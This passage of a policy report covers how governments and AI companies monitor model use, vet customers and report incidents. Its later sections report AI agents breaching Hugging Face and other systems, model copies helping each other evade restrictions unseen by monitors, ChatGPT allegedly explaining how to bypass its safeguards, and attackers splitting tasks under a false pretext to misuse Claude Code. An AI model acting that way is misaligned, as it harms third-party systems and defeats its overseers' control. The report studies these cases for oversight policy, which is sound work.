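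At that size, the rule restricts training much more than serving. The training run described earlier took 65 days on 16,000 H100s and would take 3.8 years on 750. DeepSeek served all its users in early 2025 with about 1,800 chips, so 750 could support a fairly popular service. Serving is also easier to divide among sites, so a company could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated data centres. Whether that would break the rule may depend on the definition of linked data centres, which covers sites networked to share resources and balance work.

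The only exempt use is running commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. Anything that generates text, images, video or code counts toward the limit. A data centre operator that relies on the exemption will need some way to know what its customer is running.

The rule also requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for indirect ownership or control (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This follows a principle that BIS restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that a chip buyer with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if the buyer is in a country that doesn't otherwise require one.

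Nvidia had already set its own limit, requiring cloud partners to meet a 51% quota of non-Chinese business, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Unlike a fixed cap, a percentage allows larger partners to rent more chips to Chinese companies, so a partner with 100,000 chips could still rent them 49,000.

China's system gives officials a file on each AI service offered to the public, covering the service's behaviour before launch. American licences cover hardware, so officials learn which companies are renting chips, but a customer can switch models without applying again. The American rules also apply to data centres in other countries, because the chips contain American technology.

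### Why large customers are easier to check

At $2 per chip-hour, the example training run would cost about $50 million. A sale that large justifies weeks of investigating the customer, and the job lasts long enough for the host to keep asking questions. Ansari likewise writes that customer checks for training deal with large, identifiable companies and long jobs, whereas model APIs receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs.

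These large customers can provide most of a host's revenue. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, provided 73% of the British cloud company Nscale's 2025 revenue. The chips Spring rented from Nscale come to about six times the new limit. Nscale could hardly have overlooked such a customer, but its filings for a US stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, so an investigator would have had to look up who owned Spring.

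Officials and suppliers can also fail to notice that a domestic company is foreign-owned. Two Californian companies that buy Nvidia's AI chips have Chinese parents, as Haslam (2026) reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. One was among Nvidia's preferred partners, and the other had changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. Still, if there are only a few big customers, a regulator can check who owns each one.

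Checking every user of a popular model by hand would be impractical. At ten minutes each, checking the 314,970 users of the hosting platform that Nixon and colleagues studied would take about 52,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 people. An automated check that wrongly rejected only one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have locked out 500,000 people, many of whom would presumably have asked for a human review.

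### The distillation dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of evading its access controls. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

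Anthropic says it traced the accounts through their internet addresses, data about the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same actors. Volume alone would not have exposed the individual accounts, which stood out only when somebody looked at them together. The figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a customer on Anthropic's lowest API tier could send in 13 minutes. The average user of the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied sent about 19,000 requests in a year.

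Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do distil their own models, and the practice isn't in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones, so obtaining answers for that purpose can breach a contract, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China at all. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

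If Anthropic's account is accurate, its admission checks failed thousands of times. The company could use its records to identify the accounts afterwards, but it couldn't take back the answers they had received. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, and an outsider would need its logs to check the attribution.

The November chip rule would not have prevented this. The campaign's 16 million exchanges come to about 100 billion tokens at the average request length on Nixon's platform. DeepSeek's 1,800 chips processed nearly eight times as many tokens in one day, so at that efficiency the campaign would have needed about 230 chips for a day. Claude may need much more computation per token, but even ten times as much would take 750 chips only three days.

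Stricter identity checks would probably have helped more. OpenAI lets each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under a similar limit, 24,000 verified accounts would require thousands of identity documents, even over a year. A well-funded company might manage that, but it would cost more and leave more evidence.

### What identity checks cost

An identity check links a person's name to every request later made from the account. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and some would stop if they had to show a passport first. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does. The risk grows when a company must also keep the conversations. Forrester warned business customers that, with 30-day retention on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, governments might be able to see data kept for safety monitoring.

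Companies can also expose users' identity documents in a breach. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring companies to delete the document after the check and keep only the result, though an investigator would then have less evidence if the document turned out to be false.

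Other people have no official proof of identity to show, and the World Bank estimates their number at about 800 million. Vetting can also favour large organisations, which have staff to fill in applications and are easier to verify. A small hospital's security team may need Mythos 5 as much as a Fortune 500 company does, but it is less likely to be among the first 100 approved.

These burdens are easier to justify when the model can do something dangerous that people can't get elsewhere. For most uses, a refused customer can switch to another company or download an open-weight model, so an ID requirement would mainly burden people who follow the rules. A regulator could therefore leave ordinary use open to anyone with an account and require proof of identity only for versions with safeguards removed or for unusually large volumes. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos already roughly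 follows the first of these rules. The distillation case complicates the volume rule, because a limit would have to count related accounts together, and the company can find those only by examining how people use its service.

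## Seeing what a model is used for

Anthropic traced the accounts in the distillation case by studying how their owners used Claude. Oversight of training can't draw on this kind of evidence, because a model in training has no customers. Once a model is deployed, the company that runs it can search most of what people ask it to do, within the limits of its contracts and privacy rules. Regulators see very little of this and mostly depend on company summaries and on records that someone has demanded, often in court.

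### How a company watches its users

A company can record on each account the flags raised by the classifiers that block dangerous requests. A series of flags is usually more informative than a single one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges with the model. By the time it was published, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024.

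Individual requests may not show what a model is being used for. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small technical tasks and told the model that they were security staff running defensive tests, so many of the requests looked harmless by themselves. After noticing suspicious activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the operation reached and banning the accounts involved.

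People make the most serious decisions about how to respond to misuse. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may contact the police.

Classifiers can only look for kinds of misuse that someone has defined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A new kind of fraud could therefore go unflagged until a victim complains.

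### Statistics without readers

A company can also study use without anyone reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this, Clio. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system then drops groups with too few users and checks the rest for private information, so analysts see only the titles and descriptions of fairly large groups.

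Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules clearly enough to stand out. A few authorised employees can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it for investigations like this one, so Clio's privacy protection depends partly on Anthropic's internal rules.

OpenAI used a related method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which studied a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a model sorted the messages into categories. The researchers never saw the text. They checked the model's labels against human labels on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They studied users' occupations in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people.

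About 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care 5.7%. Users were sending roughly 2.5 billion messages a day by then, so the health category came to more than 140 million a day. A health regulator could learn from such figures that a general chatbot had become a major source of advice, although its developer had never offered it as a medical product.

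The study is much less useful for finding misuse. It left out banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of training or said they were under 18. It also covered only consumer plans, not programs using the API. Even without those gaps, a sample of 1.1 million conversations would contain only about one example of something that happens once in a million.

### Finding one message in a million

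To find rare events, a company has to check all the traffic, which leads to false alarms. Suppose users send 2.5 billion messages a day and one in a million is dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. All these figures except the daily total are assumptions.

| | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in a day | 2,500 | About 2.5 billion |
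| Flagged | 2,375 | About 2.5 million |
| Missed or correctly ignored | 125 | About 2.5 billion |

The detector raises about 1,050 false alarms for every dangerous message it finds. The earlier example of spotting training runs had only about five false alarms per find, because dangerous messages are much rarer. At a minute per flag, reading one day's flags would take about 5,200 people working eight hours each.

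The assumed error rate isn't especially pessimistic. Classifiers that Anthropic tested against requests about chemical and biological weapons in early 2025 increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, nearly four times the assumed rate.

Companies can reduce the number of messages people must review by checking flagged messages again with a slower model. If that model keeps 95% of the dangerous messages and clears 99% of the harmless ones, 2,256 dangerous messages and about 25,000 false alarms remain. 57 people could read all of these in a day. Real classifiers may do worse together because they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both could flag a murder scene in a novel as dangerous.

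Counting flags per account also helps separate misuse from false alarms. An ordinary user who sends 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more, if the errors are independent. Somebody who sends ten dangerous messages will almost certainly get at least three flags. However, this method may wrongly single out a novelist whose work triggers the same false alarm every day, and it can miss a criminal who needs only one answer or spreads requests over many accounts.

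The same detector would be much more reliable for a more common problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intentions. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 1.25 million messages, and about one flag in three would be correct. A regulator told that a classifier is "95% accurate" therefore needs to ask how often the problem occurs.

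### What OpenAI found in October 2026

OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns and described them in a report on October 8, 2026. The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

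The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), so OpenAI could read about work they did elsewhere. In one report, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet had covered one such event. A Polish news report about it then led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

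OpenAI still had to compare the memos with outside evidence, because the operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused. A government that received only the ChatGPT logs could easily have overestimated the campaign's effect.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly. They invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, starting in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's report. Their social media comments attracted little attention, but Antoniuk notes that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the work looked like a commercial contractor's and couldn't identify the people behind it. Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, so OpenAI's regional block didn't keep them out.

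OpenAI had exposed another Russian operation less than two months earlier. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. These reports are good evidence that account-level monitoring can find organised misuse, but they can't show what proportion of campaigns it finds, since nobody outside the company has a list of those it missed.

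### What reaches the state

The EU expects developers of the most advanced models to monitor them after release. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls this post-market monitoring. A developer must gather information about the model's abilities, behaviour and effects to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. A developer that sells a product built on its own model must also monitor the model inside that product.

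The measure lists possible methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and monitoring of reasoning that outsiders can't see. Developers must consider these methods but don't have to use any particular one. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the one with the fewest safeguards. This improves the evidence about what the model can do, but the evaluators don't see what customers do with it.

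The AI Office learns about use mainly from the Model Report, which each developer must send it. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". The measure sets no minimum detail, so a developer could presumably satisfy it with broad categories. Companies that don't sign the Code, as Meta declined to do in July 2025, must show compliance with the AI Act another way. The Commission can ask for more under Article 91, as it did in August with questions about monitoring. In the United States, California and New York don't require regular usage statistics.

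EU rules on logs are stricter for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, which must record events automatically. The company that supplies the system and the business that uses it must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and a national authority can ask the supplier for access. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after those dates, they will not cover an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT.

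Police can obtain individual conversations through the courts. OpenAI's US policy requires a subpoena, court order or warrant for account details and a search warrant for content. OpenAI may disclose data without any of these in an emergency that threatens someone's life. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. Investigators already knew the prompts because someone they suspected of running child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent about some harmless questions to ChatGPT.

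Such requests were rare in late 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI reported 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts. For the first half of 2025, it reported 119 requests for account information, 26 for content and one emergency request. These figures predate the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the widespread use of agents, so they may not reflect current demand. They also exclude cases where OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative, and records that private parties obtain in lawsuits.

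### The order for 20 million conversations

The largest known demand for ChatGPT conversations came from newspapers. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for real users. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their content. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025.

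The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024. After the publishers accepted the smaller number, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

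OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. That would still leave 2,000 relevant ones, and the publishers also needed the irrelevant ones to work out how common copying was. Wang thought the court had protected users adequately by reducing the number from tens of billions, removing identifying details and restricting who could see the files. Stein added that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded.

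The order shows regulators that a company can prepare a very large random sample of conversations and that a court can force it to do so. The sample would contain about 20 examples of something that occurs once in a million conversations, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. It is nearly useless for finding a particular dangerous user, because with tens of billions of conversations on file, each had less than a one-in-500 chance of selection.

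### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

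O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

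What happened inside OpenAI is in dispute. About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a US law firm campaigning on the case. Complaints filed by victims allege that the investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). No court has ruled on these allegations.

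OpenAI's monitoring did detect the account in June 2025, and people reviewed it, so the dispute is mainly about when the company should tell someone else. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would report the same account under the new ones. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider the danger imminent. A looser rule will catch more real threats but also send the police to more innocent people. OpenAI has pointed out that unannounced police visits can distress young people.

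Officials had difficulty getting the records. OpenAI shared the second account with the police when it discovered it, but refused to give the conversations to the provincial government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province sued in California in September. Its privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked a British Columbia court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

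A journalist made some of the conversations public before any government did. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), they showed ChatGPT explaining how to get around its own safeguards. If so, the records matter for judging the product as well as the decision not to call the police. Officials had been discussing both for seven months without the records.

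In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits and keep the thousands of messages sealed. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) sets out its arguments. OpenAI contends that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

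OpenAI lost the dispute over the records in early December, when the judge ordered it to make the shooter's ChatGPT conversations public with most of the redactions removed (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The order came almost ten months after the shooting. A court in the company's home country issued it because the company had made its decision there. A regulator in another country could have a strong interest in a conversation but no quick way to get it.

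### Retention and zero data retention

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the records at least still existed. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations normally stay on OpenAI's servers until the user deletes them, and for up to 30 days after that. Retention limits are often shorter for businesses that use models through an API. The table uses the vendor documents that Ansari reviewed.

| Service | Records for abuse monitoring |
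|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Logs for 30 days |
| OpenAI API, "Modified Abuse Monitoring" | Logs without customer content, if OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No customer content, and no stored responses |
| Google's cloud, standard terms | 90 days |
| Google's cloud, certain advanced models | 60 days |

The advanced models in the last row include Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used an app built on OpenAI's API under standard terms, OpenAI would normally have deleted the logs from June 2025 by the end of July, six months before the shooting. A record would have remained if OpenAI had set the logs aside for an investigation or the app's owner had kept its own copy.

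Under zero data retention, a classifier can still check a request as it arrives and block it. But investigators can't return to the text a month later, when they know what to look for, and a court can't order a company to hand over text it never stored. The company still has billing records, which can show that an account sent a million requests but not what they were about.

Customers have good reasons to want this. A law firm may owe its clients confidentiality, and a hospital has to limit who can read patients' data. A regulator could ask them to keep their own logs instead, as the EU will for high-risk systems. But then the customer, who may be the one misusing the model, would hold the evidence.

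### Private computing

Some services prevent the company from reading conversations even while the model is answering. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google announced a similar system in November 2025. The user's device uses attestation to check the software on a sealed-off server, then encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. The server returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple's engineers can't read the text, even if Apple is served with a warrant.

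Private computing may come to ChatGPT too. In November 2025, while fighting the order for 20 million conversations, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices. It would build automated systems to detect safety problems, and a small team of people would review only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life.

A classifier inside a sealed server could work the same way, blocking requests and releasing only the number blocked. Regulators would have to test the classifier in advance, because nobody could check its decisions against the original messages. False alarms would also be a bigger problem, because human reviewers normally clear wrongly flagged users such as the novelist.

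Ansari describes another source of information that doesn't involve reading text. Many large models consist of smaller parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A regulator might be able to infer from a log of active experts whether a customer was using the model for coding, reasoning or looking up facts. Models already generate this information while running, but none of the vendors makes it available, and he thinks a regulator would need two to three years to get it. Like token counts, it would reveal little about the customer's purpose.

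### Agents leave their records in several places

Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent runs on a developer's model, searches catalogues through another company's tool and orders from a supplier's website. The hospital knows what it asked the agent to do. The developer may have the model's reasoning and the instruction to buy. The tool's operator has a record of the search, and the supplier has an order that may look as if a person placed it.

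If the agent buys the wrong drug, an investigator may need all four records to find out why. The companies may use different account names and delete their logs at different times. If the developer deletes its log after 30 days and the hospital discovers the mistake after 40, the record of the model's reasoning will be gone.

Some vendors already sign reasoning and tool calls. These signatures would help connect the pieces if outsiders could check them, but Ansari found no vendor that allows this. A simpler improvement would be a common task number that each company passes to the next, although a dishonest deployer could leave it out.

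People who misuse AI also divide their work among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages, along with websites and social media accounts. One developer might see a request to translate a letter and another a request to collect names from a public website, and neither would have much reason to suspect fraud. Developers can share information about suspicious accounts, but a regulator with access to only one developer would still see only part of the activity.

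### The privacy case against wider access

Opponents of wider access can point out that removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. Chatbot conversations are usually longer and more personal than searches, and they often describe relatives or colleagues who haven't agreed to share their information.

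Governments may also use this access for other purposes. Changing the classifier's instructions would let a system that searches for people planning an attack search for people planning a protest instead. Errors also have serious consequences once the police are involved. In the example above, 25,000 false alarms a day remained after the second check. If human reviewers cleared 99% of them and sent the rest to the police, officers would still receive reports on 250 harmless people a day, or about 91,000 a year. Ansari adds that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology.

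Supporters of more access reply that companies already search these conversations, so stricter secrecy mostly protects the companies from scrutiny. In June 2025, OpenAI alone decided what counted as a credible threat, and it had an interest in how the public saw that decision. The EU's law on large online platforms is a possible model. Since October 2025, it has allowed vetted researchers to apply for data that the platforms don't publish. Researchers could study a random sample of conversations on the company's machines and take away only totals. This would be safer than AOL's release because outsiders would never get a copy, though the researchers could still recognise someone.

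The privacy objections are strongest against giving officials a live feed or a general power to search. Dangerous users would have good reason to switch to private services or run a model themselves, while everyone else remained under observation. For a named suspect, the police can already get access with a warrant, which requires them to explain their suspicion to a judge.

Those objections hardly apply to figures about the monitoring itself. A regulator could require a company to report each quarter how many accounts its classifiers flagged, how many its staff reviewed, how many they recommended reporting to the police and how often managers rejected those recommendations. It could also ask for error rates, measured on a random sample that includes unflagged messages. None of these figures would reveal a conversation. They would not have identified the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, but Canadian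 officials could have learned before the shooting how high OpenAI had set its threshold and questioned it.

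## Learning of incidents

Canadian officials didn't hear about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account until after the shooting, because OpenAI had decided not to report it. Some laws now limit this discretion by requiring AI companies to report serious harm within a fixed time. But these laws cover few developers, and a company can only report harm that it has noticed and traced to its own model, so regulators still learn of many incidents from people outside the companies.

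*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three complaint channels that the European Commission opened when its enforcement powers took effect in August. Any person or company can report a suspected breach of the rules the AI Office enforces. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and people who work with AI providers can report violations in confidence. California's Office of Emergency Services also takes reports from the public.

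Much of the remaining information about incidents comes from researchers, lawsuits and journalists. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news. Companies' own monitoring software also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

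### Duties to report

The table is based on Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of laws and, for the EU's Code of Practice, on act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
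| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Developers that signed the Code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As under Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 (voluntary) |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
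| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; another appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

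Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois has passed a law much like New York's, with the same 72-hour limit and starting date.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't qualify because the harm must have already happened.

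California's "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk

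Only the last of the four categories can apply before anyone is hurt. The law defines a "catastrophic" risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident in which a chatbot contributed to one user's death would probably fall outside all four categories.

The Code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. In its first report, the developer gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the model, the chain of events, the evidence and its response, and states what it doesn't know yet. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, including an analysis of the cause and any related near misses. It must keep the documents for at least five years. The Commission says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which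 should make developers less reluctant to file early.

These duties don't cover most companies that use AI. A bank with a customer-service chatbot doesn't have to report to the AI Office under Article 55, because that article covers only the model's developer. Article 73 will reach further, but national authorities are behind schedule. According to 高, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point.

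The public sees very little of what companies file. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals. There appears to be no official count for the EU, and outsiders have learned of filings mainly because journalists asked.

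### The summer of 2026

The rules had their first serious test when AI models at several companies got into other organisations' computers during testing. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, runs a platform where developers share models and data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | RubyGems, a public library of software, suspends new registrations for four days |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems |
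| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has already reported to law enforcement |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 30 | Anthropic begins to disclose incidents involving Claude |
| August 2 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| September 5 | OpenAI confirms that its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the last of four incidents |
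| September 11–12 | Outside researchers reveal that OpenAI agents used RubyGems in May, and OpenAI confirms it |
| September 18 | The Commission confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems |
| By October 9 | The Commission demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| December 6 | The Commission is still assessing their replies |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company knew that an AI agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but not which model the agent ran on. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days passed before OpenAI came forward. A victim with good logs of an attack may still need the developer to identify the model.

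OpenAI was slower to notice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, says the company did not detect the breach for days. There had been earlier signs. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes a conference talk where two OpenAI employees explained that copies of the model had been helping each other get around their restrictions. The monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour missed it for about two months, until heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. Some of the models' written reasoning seemed to recognise that the actions were illegitimate, but nobody had a workable way to find those passages among millions of records.

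Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI also gave the AI Office formal notice of the case. Benifei's complaint still has merit, because Hugging Face's security staff and OpenAI brought the case to light without any help from EU supervision.

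By July 29, Hugging Face had released a 23-page report and OpenAI a short update, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. The Commission still demanded more information. Commissioner Virkkunen said its first requests to developers also asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the decision on formal investigations could slip to January.

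Anthropic's four incidents also happened during cybersecurity tests. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. An outside investigator would want the logs partly because this assessment is the developer's own.

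Fischer and Presta give two examples of incidents that took much longer to reach officials or the public. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

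The gap was four months for RubyGems. The site had removed more than 500 malicious files in May, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to perform harmless tasks and gather public information. It couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly.

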